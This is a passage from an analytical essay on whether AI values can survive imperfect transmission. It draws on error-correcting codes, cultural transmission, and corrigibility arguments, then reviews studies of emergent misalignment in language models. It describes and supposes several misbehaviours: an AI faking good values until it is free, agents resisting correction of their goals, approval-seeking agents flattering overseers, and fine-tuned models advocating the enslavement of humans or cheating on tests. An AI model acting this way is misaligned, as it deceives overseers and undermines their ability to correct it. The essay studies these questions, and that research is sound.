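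People might also be able to reduce the danger without making the AI's values more accurate. If they promised the AI a share of the future that raised its value from 0.05 to 0.5, and the AI believed they would keep the promise, it would need better than even odds for an attempt to be worthwhile. Carlsmith recommends looking for commitments of this kind.

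## Whether errors can be repaired after transmission

Premise 5 of the exact-copy argument, absence of repair, is that nothing corrects an error once a mind has received the wrong values. One reader stated it bluntly in the comments on *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), a debate between MIRI's then director and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. The reader expected an AI to become enormously powerful very quickly, and its goals to become permanently fixed once it understood itself well enough to rewrite itself.

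Communications engineers can say precisely when a receiver can repair a damaged message on its own, and this suggests what a mind would need to repair its values.

### A code that locates its own errors

Richard Hamming worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories, where the computers could detect a fault but not fix it, so calculations often stopped over weekends when nobody was there. In *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes* (1950), Hamming showed how a machine could find the error, correct it and carry on.

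One of Richard Hamming's codes uses seven binary digits to carry four digits of information. The other three are checks, and the sender sets each one so that a certain group of four positions contains an even number of ones. Only 16 of the 128 possible strings pass all three checks, and the other 112 are meaningless.

For example, the string for the number 12 is 0111100. If interference changes the fifth digit, the receiver gets 0111000 and finds this:

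| Positions checked | Digits received | Number of ones | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5, 7 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | Fails |
| 2, 3, 6, 7 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | Passes |
| 4, 5, 6, 7 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | Fails |

Only position 5 is in both groups that failed and not in the group that passed, so the receiver changes the fifth digit back.

The repair works because any two valid strings differ in at least three positions, so a string with one wrong digit is closer to the original valid string than to any other. Each valid string and the seven strings that differ from it by one digit form a group of eight, and the 16 groups together account for all 128 possible strings. Each group is a basin of attraction, because correction leads from any of its eight strings to the same message.

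Two errors move the string closer to a different valid string. If interference changes the first two digits of 0111100, the receiver gets 1011100. The nearest valid string is now 1001100, so the receiver changes the third digit, which was correct, and reads the message as 4 instead of 12. Hamming addressed this by adding an eighth digit that makes the total number of ones even. The receiver can then still repair one error, and it can also detect two, but it can't locate them, so the message has to be sent again.

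Phone numbers have very little redundancy, but bank card numbers have some. The last digit of a card number is calculated from the others, so a website can detect when a customer mistypes it. Whether values are more like phone numbers or card numbers depends on how they are related. If a mind lost the idea of fairness but still objected to queue-jumping and unequal pay, those objections could reveal the loss, much as a failed check reveals a mistyped card number.

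But a receiver that doesn't know the code can't repair errors. A machine without Hamming's three rules can't detect the error in 0111000. For values, the equivalent of those rules would be some knowledge of which sets of values are plausible, and that knowledge would have to survive the error. It could be part of how the receiver's mind works, or come with the values as a method for revising them. The receiver could also get it from the people who first held the values, if it can still ask them.

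### How people pass on values

People pass on values without any deliberate code, and there are two main accounts of how. The biologist Richard Dawkins, in *Memes*, a chapter of *The Selfish Gene* (1976), proposed that tunes, fashions and beliefs, which he called memes, spread from brain to brain by imitation, much as genes spread from body to body. He admitted that ideas don't look much like faithful copies, since a scientist who passes on an idea usually changes it a little.

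Some practices survive careless copying. In Time's *The Selfish Meme*, Dawkins recalls his father teaching him to fold a square of paper into a Chinese junk. He has also imagined two lines of children. In one, each child copies the previous child's drawing of a junk, and the drawings soon become unrecognisable. In the other, each child teaches the next to fold a junk, and the last junk may be as good as the first. A clumsy child might fold the paper a few millimetres off centre, but the next child will still aim for the centre.

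The anthropologist Dan Sperber thinks this is not copying, because the next child sees a crooked fold and works out what it was supposed to be. In *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000), he argues that things can be very similar, and each can cause the next, without any being a copy. When a yawn spreads around a room, for instance, nobody learns how to yawn from the person opposite.

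In Sperber's account, traditions are stable because many minds change what they receive in the same direction. He calls the forms that variants drift towards "cultural attractors". *What are cultural attractors?* (Buskell, 2017) separates the psychology of learning from two other causes of attraction, people's motives and their surroundings. *The Trouble with Memes* argues that culture is rarely transmitted faithfully, but that its endless variants still fit constraints set by the human mind. *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution* (Morin, 2016) argues that transmission depends less on imitation or teaching than on abilities such as arguing and choosing whom to trust.

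Michael Kalish, Thomas Griffiths and Stephan Lewandowsky published an experiment in 2007 that shows how learners reshape what they receive. Participants learned to predict the length of one bar from the length of another, and their answers in a test became the training examples for the next person. The researchers ran 32 chains of nine people each, with eight chains for each of four starting conditions. As the first bar got longer, the second got longer, got shorter, followed a curve, or varied at random. Whatever the first person learned, most of the chains ended with the second bar getting longer as the first did.

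These learners would have been very good at repairing the message if it had originally been that the second bar gets longer, but they also replaced the opposite message with this one. Griffiths and Kalish already had a theoretical explanation for this. Suppose learners start out 90% confident in rule A over rule B, and each sees a single example, which points to their teacher's rule 80% of the time. They update their confidence by the laws of probability, then pick a rule at random, with each rule's chance equal to their updated confidence in it. A learner whose teacher holds B will pick A about 75% of the time. After three generations, about 90% of learners hold A, whichever rule the first teacher had.

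Bars are very different from values, and real children have many teachers and see many more examples, which should preserve more of the original message. But the experiment shows that learners reconstruct what they already expect, which may not be what the sender meant. If human values stay recognisable because human minds repair errors in transmission, an AI with a different kind of mind could reconstruct different values. The difference would be smaller if the natural abstraction hypothesis is right and the world leads very different minds to similar concepts.

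### Raising a machine among people

Goertzel (2015) thinks that a suitable upbringing could give a machine the right values. *Superintelligence*, his review of Nick Bostrom's book of the same name, discusses Bostrom's example of an AI that has to make people smile and paralyses their faces into permanent grins. Goertzel considers this a problem for systems that maximise an explicit formula. He asks what would happen with a system that instead "implicitly absorbs complex human values from its interactions" with people. He admits that it could still learn the wrong lessons.

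Goertzel turned this idea into two theses, first in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies and later in a journal paper. The paper, *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems*, calls them far from proven. One, the value learning thesis, concerns a system that grows from below human-level intelligence up to it. Its teachers consistently show it human values in real situations, and it has little computing power to spare. Goertzel thinks such a system will very probably come to hold those values sincerely.

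His reason is that values as complex as ours would be hard to fake, just as a web of lies soon becomes hard to maintain. It would therefore be easier for a system with limited resources to have these values than to fake them. He compares this to people who live in a foreign culture and come to adopt it sincerely.

A mind that fakes human values has to know everything a sincere mind knows about them, and it also needs a goal of its own. If that goal is as simple as making paperclips, it adds little to what the mind needs. Faking is also easier if the mind has to do it only when someone is watching.

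Kaj Sotala, who has written for MIRI, gives other reasons for doubt in *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*. Sotala describes someone high on the psychopathy spectrum who was socially successful, even charming, but thought until quite late in life that people cried as a strategy to win sympathy. This person didn't understand that the pain was real until a partner wept in their arms. Before that, they had behaved convincingly despite a completely wrong picture of other people. An AI might make the same discovery too late, after it had settled on other values, and use it only to deceive people better.

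Sotala also suggests that people's values depend partly on their needs. The idea came from a reader of Goertzel's essay, who pointed out that many people resist animal rights because they like meat. An AI doesn't eat, so it could start with ordinary human views about cows and soon come to value a cow's life as much as a person's. But because it depends on electricity, it might be slower than people to change its mind about global warming. If Sotala is right, a machine would have to share many of our needs, as well as our lessons, for its values to develop as ours do.

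Goertzel's value evolution thesis concerns what happens after a machine has acquired human values. He expects an AI that improves itself carefully, undoing any changes it regrets, to end up with much the same range of values as people who upgraded their own brains with equal care. Each version would be acceptable to the one before it, but the last might seem outrageous to the first. Goertzel doesn't mind, because human values have always changed like this. He doesn't require later values to match the original ones, so his thesis gives little reason to expect that a missing value would be restored.

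### Many weak constraints

The AI researcher Richard Loosemore argued in 2014 that a popular kind of disaster story makes no sense. In the story, programmers tell an AI to maximise human happiness, and it puts everyone on a dopamine drip while knowing that this contradicts almost everything people mean by happiness. Loosemore asked why such a machine would not have failed much earlier, for example by writing a sonnet when someone told it to put a red block on a green one.

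The design he favours makes every decision by satisfying a very large number of weak constraints at once, none of them decisive. A faulty rule that equates happiness with dopamine would compete with thousands of other things the system has learned, including that people miss their families and refuse to be drugged.

The advantage of having many constraints is easy to calculate in a simplified version where the majority decides. If each constraint has a 40% chance of being wrong, the majority of 101 constraints is wrong only about 2% of the time, and the majority of 1,001 is almost never wrong.

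This calculation assumes that the errors are independent. If a developer taught the system everything through satisfaction ratings, thousands of constraints could share the same mistake, and adding more wouldn't help. Some human values also don't behave like votes. Most people would not allow a murder even if it made a thousand small conveniences possible, so a system in which no single constraint is decisive would need a great many constraints that oppose murder.

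Sotala agrees with Loosemore that the dopamine story is unrealistic. He criticises *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, by Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, for conflating the claim that an AI indifferent to what people value can do harm with the claim that it is hard to make an AI care. He thinks their examples support only the first claim. But he points out that an AI with the wrong values could recognise a test and behave well until it was free. Writing good sonnets on request shows that a machine understands requests, but not what it would do if it no longer had to follow them. Sotala still thinks the problem is hard, but now expects that enough careful people could probably solve it.

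### An agent that wants to be corrected

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Corrigibility* (2017) that an agent with imperfect values can still help people improve them. He notes that one might expect the opposite because an agent prefers to build successors that share its preferences, so any distortion in the human preferences it received would persist or grow.

But suppose the agent wants to serve the preferences of its overseer, the person it works for, whatever those preferences turn out to be. Even if it knows them only roughly, it knows that the overseer would want it to understand them better. It will therefore welcome corrections and build successors that understand the overseer more accurately. Any agent that starts close enough to this attitude moves towards it, so the attitude has a basin of attraction, and nobody has to transmit the overseer's values exactly.

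*AGI and Lock-in* (2023) supports part of this. It compares an AI that intends to do what a central authority wants with one that merely shares most of the authority's values. In an unfamiliar situation, the first has a reason to ask what to do, while the second may simply act. Asking is like requesting a new message when Hamming's eighth digit reveals two errors.

Some agents that seem helpful are outside Christiano's basin. An agent that seeks its overseer's approval, rather than an accurate idea of the overseer's preferences, will also ask questions and accept corrections. But it could get more approval by flattering or misleading the overseer, and it would get better at this as its abilities improved. Nobody has measured how wide the basin is or how often training produces agents inside it.

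Wei Dai raised a different problem in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022). The overseer may be wrong about their own values. They may give too much weight to the ideology of their time, avoid arguments against their moral beliefs, or not know which of the new experiences that AI makes possible are safe to try. Wei Dai treats the overseer and the AI as a single agent with distorted values. For this agent to reach the right values, human values need a wide basin of attraction too. But if they have one, other methods of giving an AI approximately human values might also be safe, and Christiano's method would lose much of its advantage.

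People's values may already be distorted, so an AI that leaves them free to change their minds doesn't create that problem. But the AI could make it worse by acting on their mistakes faster than they can discover them.

### Passing on a procedure

Yudkowsky's own proposal for working out values is coherent extrapolated volition, which he described in 2004. An AI would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. In one of his examples, a man has to choose between two boxes and wants the one with a diamond in it. He asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so someone who understood his wish would give him B. The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree, which is what "coherent" refers to. People would also have a say in how the AI extrapolates and interprets their wishes.

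Sending a procedure instead of a list of values makes some errors harmless. For example, an old method finds the square root of 2 by starting with any positive guess, dividing 2 by it, averaging the guess and the result, and repeating these steps with the average as the new guess. Starting from 10, this gives 5.1, 2.75, 1.74, 1.44 and 1.41, the last of which is correct to two decimal places. If someone makes a mistake halfway through, the later steps repair it, as long as the number stays positive.

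But the method can't repair an error in the number whose square root it is finding. Someone who writes 3 instead of 2 will get 1.73 and see nothing wrong. Writing 2.02 instead of 2 does little harm, because the answer will be 1.42 instead of 1.41. An error in the procedure can be worse. Someone who starts at 1 and forgets to take the average will get 2, then 1, then 2 again, and never reach the answer.

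Similarly, an AI that extrapolated people's wishes could recover from many mistakes about what they believe today, because the extrapolated people would be better informed. It might not recover from a mistake about whose wishes count. If it treated persuading people as informing them, each round of extrapolation could take them further from anything they would now accept. The procedure also has to distinguish what people want from the mistakes they make, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this can't be done from behaviour alone.

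The procedure therefore doesn't have to be exact in every detail, but nobody knows which details matter most. Letting people's extrapolated wishes decide how to extrapolate would help only if the AI's first version of the procedure were good enough to work out what those people would decide. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests a way to catch some errors. When an institution faces a new question, it could restart several copies of a mind that holds the original values, give them the relevant information in different ways, and have them discuss the answer. If the copies disagreed, the institution would know that the outcome depended on how they had learned about the problem. This method would miss a fault that all the copies shared, because they would agree on the same wrong answer.

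### When the standard is wrong

All these methods face the same objection. An agent judges a proposed correction by its current values, so it may reject the correction of an error in those values. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that agents with very different goals would each have a reason to protect their own. An agent that wants paperclips can expect more of them if its future self wants them too. In the debate with Goertzel, Muehlhauser likewise thought that a machine whose goal was to reshape every molecule into Mickey Mouse would probably not choose to change that goal.

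A machine could protect its goals very well. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, keeping several copies of some data and using the version most of them share makes the chance of accidental damage fall exponentially with the number of copies. But this also preserves any mistakes in the original. Keeping copies doesn't stop a machine's values from shifting as it learns. An institution could often reset the machine to an earlier state, but that would restore the mistakes too.

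Goertzel doubts that advanced machines would guard their goals like this. His 2015 review argues that if machines competed for power, those willing to build very different successors would probably defeat those that insisted on continuity. He may be right, but such a contest would favor whatever traits help machines win, and there is little reason to expect it to turn wrong values into human ones.

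The objection is less convincing for a mind that lacks only boredom, the first of the three minds in *Value is Fragile*. Suppose this mind plans to replay one perfect experience forever, and people tell it they would dread such a future. Whether it changes its plan depends on how it judges corrections.

An agent that received human values without boredom won't find the gap by checking its values for consistency. Its other values, such as discovery and friendship, may lead it to add some variety, but none of them counts against repetition itself. If it judges a proposal to add boredom by its present ranking of futures, it will refuse. Suppose it gives a future of endless repetition 100 points and a varied future 60. Accepting boredom would lead it to choose the varied future, a loss of 40 points by its present values.

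But the mind that Yudkowsky describes has almost all human morals and metamorals, so besides its own enjoyment, it cares about respecting other people's wishes and finding out whether it is wrong. If these considerations are worth more than 40 points to it, it will accept the correction. People do something similar when everyone around them winces at a joke they thought was harmless. They may not see what was wrong with it, but they take the reaction as evidence that something was.

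Yudkowsky could reply that the missing part might be this willingness to treat people's reactions as evidence. The mind would then know that people dread endless repetition but regard this only as a curious fact about them. Losing this willingness would be much more dangerous than losing boredom, because it would also prevent the mind from repairing other mistakes by asking people. The inherited standards for accepting correction therefore have to be right enough to make the mind consult people when its own judgement is wrong.

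Even a mind with the right standards needs time to use them. Sotala compares an AI that gained intelligence too quickly to a toddler who became a genius but kept a toddler's morality. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, recommend that self-improvement start slowly and involve people closely, although they doubt any method can guarantee a friendly result. The mind without boredom might accept people's advice, but only if it heard the advice before it replaced them all with the same perfect experience.

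## What language models show about connected values

Nobody can change one of a person's values and check what happens to the rest, but researchers can do something close to this with a language model. They fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small set of examples, and compare its answers to unrelated questions before and after. If its values are separate items, only the trained behaviour should change. Here, a model's values are just the tendencies that show up in its answers, whether or not it cares about anything the way people do.

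### From insecure code to enslaving humans

In a February 2025 paper, Jan Betley and colleagues described an effect they named emergent misalignment. Nature published a later version in January 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant gives the user code with security holes. According to the publisher's summary, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. Some answers suggested that AI should enslave humans, and others gave violent advice.

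Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class. So the effect seems to have depended on the examples implying that the assistant would secretly harm someone who trusted it.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same thing with bad advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct and incorrect answers. Models trained on the incorrect answers became broadly misaligned, while models trained on the correct ones did not. On a test of 44 questions, training on subtly wrong health advice led to misaligned answers 61.5% of the time, compared with 17.7% for training on insecure code. Mixing in correct answers didn't always prevent misalignment, which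 appeared with health advice even when only a quarter of the examples were wrong.

The effect also appeared when the researchers rewarded a reasoning model for giving wrong answers, without showing it any examples of bad answers. A reward is a single number, which contains far less information than a written answer. Wang and colleagues suggest that broad misalignment is easy to specify because the model already has some representation of it.

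If a model had learned each value separately, teaching it to give bad advice about brakes would not affect its opinions about who should rule the world. These results are good evidence against premise 2 (independence) for language models. But they show only that some values change together, and a single misalignment score can't show which ones.

### Which values move together

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets that can cause emergent misalignment, and tested them on 3,202 questions and prompts, leaving out those on the same subject as the training data. They measured each change as a share of the room for things to get worse. If a model deceived people in half of its answers before training and in three-quarters afterwards, for instance, the score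 would be 0.5, because the rate rose by half of what was possible. These are some of the averages over the 13 datasets:

| Model | All eight behaviours | Deception | Flattery | Discrimination | Help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
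| Gemma-4-31B | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

If values were independent, all these numbers would be close to zero, and if they were fully connected, the numbers in each row would be about the same. Most models are in between. For example, Gemma-3-4B became much more deceptive but hardly more flattering. But deception was already common before training, at rates of 46% to 70%, so the deception scores represent fairly small rises in the actual rate.

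The two newest models, in the last two rows, barely changed except for Gemma's deception score. They may have learned very little from the training, so this doesn't show that their values are better separated. When Domingues and colleagues trained the models to make up facts and then tested for this on new subjects, Llama scored 0.97, Gemma-4-31B 0.01 and Qwen3.8-27B 0.00. If a model hasn't learned the bad habit, the habit can't spread to its other behavior. In Qwen's case, the fine-tuning method also left parts of most layers untouched.

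The training data affected which behaviours changed. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the eight questions that most studies use, but it increased discrimination by 0.18. Two fine-tuned models with identical scores on those questions usually differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour. Someone who knows roughly how badly a model has gone wrong can therefore make only a fair guess at which behaviours have changed.

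### Villains and neighbours

There are two main explanations of why the damage spreads. Wang and colleagues think the model adopts a character. They used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to break the model's internal activity into about two million simpler features. One feature, which they call the toxic persona, was most active on text that quotes morally dubious characters. Turning it up in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and turning it down in the misaligned models suppressed the problem.

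On this account, GPT-4o learned from its training text to imitate many kinds of people, including villains. Villains are more likely than decent people to write sabotaged code, so training on sabotaged code makes the model more likely to imitate a villain, including a villain's views on money, marriage and world government. The fine-tuning may also weaken a better character. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes a feature that is most active where the assistant's reply begins and became less active after training on bad advice. Increasing its activity again reduced misaligned answers to below 1%.

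If this is right, values are connected in the model because they go together in the people and characters described in its training text. Schwartz's surveys show the same kind of correlation. Such correlations help predict what someone who cheats will do next, but they don't explain why cheating is wrong.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the idea of an evil character explains too little. They took 822 requests that people had sent to chatbots and used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how close each request was to the training examples. The closer a request was, the worse the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The correlation between distance and badness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the same models before fine-tuning.

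That correlation exaggerates how well anyone could predict a single answer, because Li and colleagues calculated it from the averages of groups of up to 20 requests, using the layer of each model where it was strongest. But three other results support their view:

- They rewrote bad medical advice and other training data as computer code without changing the content. The code versions caused about half as much misalignment on average.
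- In one model, the internal direction associated with misalignment was similar after training on bad medical and bad financial advice (0.77 on a scale where 1 is identical), but unrelated after training on medical advice and insecure code (−0.04). Removing the medical direction from the medically trained model cut its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the insecure-code direction instead raised them to 15.3%.
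- When they simply told the original models to be evil, the badness of the answers did not consistently fall with distance from the training examples.

The first result is the hardest to reconcile with the view that the model's values themselves change. Bad medical advice is equally bad in a sentence or a Python function, so a change in the model's concern for patients should spread equally far in both cases. The second result shows that no single direction for badness works for every kind of training, though similar datasets seem to share one.

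The two explanations may be compatible, since a model could switch to a bad character only in situations that resemble those in which it learned to be bad. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports an experiment that suggests this. The researchers first trained a model to respond under a particular opening instruction as it would under its default one. When they then taught it new behaviours under that instruction, the behaviours spread more widely in all nine conditions than they did without the first step. How far a behaviour spreads seems to depend partly on how close the model is to its usual character when it learns the behaviour.

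The connections between a language model's values depend on what the model treats as similar, and people may not see the same similarities. Even if honesty and kindness are connected in people, a developer cannot assume that training a model on one will improve the other.

### A connection that people would call a mistake

English speakers use "good" for deeds, sentences and watches, but they don't infer a watch's price from its owner's morals. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether language models also keep moral, grammatical and economic value separate. They started with 17 actions, from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer drugs. For each action, they wrote four versions with increasing numbers of grammatical errors and four others that mentioned an irrelevant object, such as a watch, at different prices.

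People kept morality and grammar apart in the first set, where their ratings of the two had a correlation of only 0.05. For the small model Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation was 0.46. On a grammar scale from −10 to 10, the model gave −3.8 to a flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, and 9.3 to one about spending retirement savings on clean water. In the large commercial models that Cho and colleagues tested, grammar ratings did not track morality, but several models' price estimates did. GPT-5.4 nano's estimates of what the objects were worth had a correlation of 0.61 with their actual prices and 0.46 with people's ratings of how moral the action was. The study compared these estimates with shop prices, not with people's estimates, so people might make some of the same mistakes.

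Cho and colleagues also looked for a direction for morality inside the models. They averaged a model's internal activity over 48 good actions, did the same for 48 bad ones, and subtracted one average from the other. They found directions for grammar and price in the same way. In one layer of Qwen2.5 7B, sentences' positions along the morality and grammar directions had a correlation of 0.75, though they should be unrelated. The correlation between morality and price was positive in early layers and strongly negative in some later ones, so the overlap is more complicated than one general scale of goodness.

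They then reversed each sentence's position along the moral direction while the model was estimating prices. At the best layer, the correlation between Qwen's estimates and the actual prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55. Its grammar ratings also improved, and its ratings of unrelated things, such as the size of animals, did not change. This suggests that moral information was interfering with its judgements of price and grammar, although removing the moral direction had not worked reliably, and it isn't clear why. Grammar and price had little effect on moral ratings.

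The connected view relies on a learner to infer the values it is missing from those it has learned, but a learner that inferred a watch's price from its owner's character would get it wrong. Cho and colleagues suspect that this kind of error and emergent misalignment have the same cause. They think fine-tuning reverses several kinds of value at once because those kinds are close together inside the model, but they have not yet tested this.

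### Whether models' preferences are consistent

Connected values should also produce reasonably consistent choices. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes. Larger models made choices that fitted a single value function more closely. But their consistent preferences were not always good, and the researchers found cases in which models valued themselves above people.

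For *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (2025), Naama Rozen and colleagues gave models a questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory. How well the answers matched the human pattern depended on the instructions, and the match was close when the researchers told the model to answer as a person who held a particular value. This shows that the model has learned which values tend to go together in people, though it could have learned this without holding those values itself.

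How models behave is better evidence than what they say they prefer. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) compared the scores of several OpenAI models on many tests of behaviour such as honesty, flattery and cheating. If good behaviour came from one underlying trait, a model that did well on one test would do well on the others. The average correlation between tests was only 0.11, though this was more than chance would produce. The strongest common factor accounted for 28% of the variation, compared with 15% to 21% by chance. Different kinds of good behaviour are therefore only weakly correlated in these models, much as Domingues and colleagues found for bad behaviour.

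### Judging well and acting well

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, thinks language models have weakened the older case for expecting AI alignment to be hard. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), he argued that writers such as Yudkowsky had seen a major difficulty in specifying a function that measures how good an outcome is. The story of the man whose device throws his mother out of a burning building depends on this difficulty. GPT-4 can rate an explosion as a terrible way to rescue someone, and Barnett thought it could evaluate ordinary cases like this about as well as most people. Developers could therefore use a model's judgements in place of the function that nobody knew how to write.

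The ratings that Cho and colleagues collected support the factual part of this. Models' moral ratings correlated with people's at 0.91 to 0.99, even for small models that handled grammar poorly. But the actions, such as donating a kidney and selling fake medicine, were easy to judge, so matching people's ratings didn't require a subtle moral sense.

Yudkowsky and others replied that the hard part was always getting an AI to act on human values, not to understand them, a point he repeats in his 2024 note on that story. Emergent misalignment illustrates the difference. Training on a few thousand examples is enough to change how GPT-4o behaves, and there is little reason to think this erases its knowledge of what people consider wrong. After Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model for insecure code, its written reasoning sometimes mentioned playing a "bad boy persona", which it could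 hardly do without some idea of what counts as bad.

Barnett argued that developers now have a target to aim at, and the reply doesn't refute this. He didn't claim that understanding guarantees good behaviour. Developers can use separate models for judging and acting, so if one model's behaviour drifts, they can still score it with an unchanged copy.

In *Emergent Alignment*, Kolář (2026) trained a small model to write insecure code and used a frozen copy of it to check the answers, prompting the copy with the question of whether they were ethical. He paired each answer that failed, as a bad example, with a better one and trained the model further on these pairs. The model still learned to write insecure code, but its average alignment score at the end was 91 out of 100, compared with 85 without the checks. The difference is small, especially since the judge that scored alignment sometimes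 gave 85 or 90 to harmless answers it disagreed with. But the wording of the question hardly mattered. Asking what Jesus would do worked about as well as asking about Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, so the check did not depend on an exact statement of human values.

Barnett's argument therefore counts mainly against premise 3 (length), since a receiver that can already judge most cases needs only a short message. It does less against premise 4 (sensitivity to error), because strong optimisation would still find the cases the receiver misjudges. For example, a receiver that marks down a sentence's grammar because the sentence describes a crime is already making such an error.

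### Whether good behaviour spreads

If bad behaviour spreads because of connections within the model, good behaviour should spread too. In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, it seemed to spread very quickly. A GPT-4o model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 17.7% of the time. After they trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, the rate fell to 0.1%. Training it on correct health advice instead reduced the rate to 0.5%, although that model remained more likely to write insecure code.

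Some recoveries of this kind may be partly an illusion. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained one model alternately on risky and safe financial advice, starting with risky advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed enough to reverse the misalignment, and the model then resisted further training on risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and the model could become misaligned again.

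Good examples can also come much earlier in training. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models from scratch and added documents about AI systems, which made up about 1% of the training text. In these documents, an AI faces a choice, such as whether to avoid being shut down, and does the right thing in some and the wrong thing in others. The researchers then asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of situations. They split these questions into two sets and had written documents about situations like those in the first set only.

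| Training text | Bad choices, first set | Bad choices, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good stories had a large effect even in situations they didn't cover, while the bad stories had no effect in such situations. Much of the benefit also lasted through post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good stories chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. But Tice and colleagues found that training on the good stories did not protect models from emergent misalignment, in which narrow bad training makes a model behave badly in other areas too.

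Jagadeesh and colleagues had more success by rewarding good behaviour directly. They chose 15 traits, such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction, and devoted 5% of a model's training to them. The model did better on 44 of 53 independent tests than one given the same amount of ordinary training. In a stricter experiment, the 5% consisted entirely of conversations about health, and the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. For example, on coding problems that could be passed only by cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 14% to 40%.

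The behavior of the model with all the traits also worsened less when Jagadeesh and colleagues later trained it to give unsafe medical answers. They say they don't yet know why. It may matter that they rewarded their model for behaving well, while Tice and colleagues trained theirs on text about other systems behaving well, but the two experiments also used very different models.

A model can apply a learned value to a new subject more easily than it can acquire a different value. For example, a model that has learned to admit uncertainty about a diagnosis might then admit it about a contract. But the exact-copy argument concerns a value that is missing altogether. A closer test would reward 14 of the 15 traits and measure the one left out. If fairness improved in a model rewarded only for honesty, caution and the other traits, that would be much better evidence that a learner can recover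 a missing value.

Because values in language models are connected, training in one area can change behaviour in others, for better or worse. Rewarding good behaviour in conversations about health may also reduce cheating in code. But a developer who overlooks bad health advice in the training data may get a model whose answers express a desire to rule the world. If values were separate, the bad advice would affect only the model's medical answers, but developers would have to teach every value in every field.
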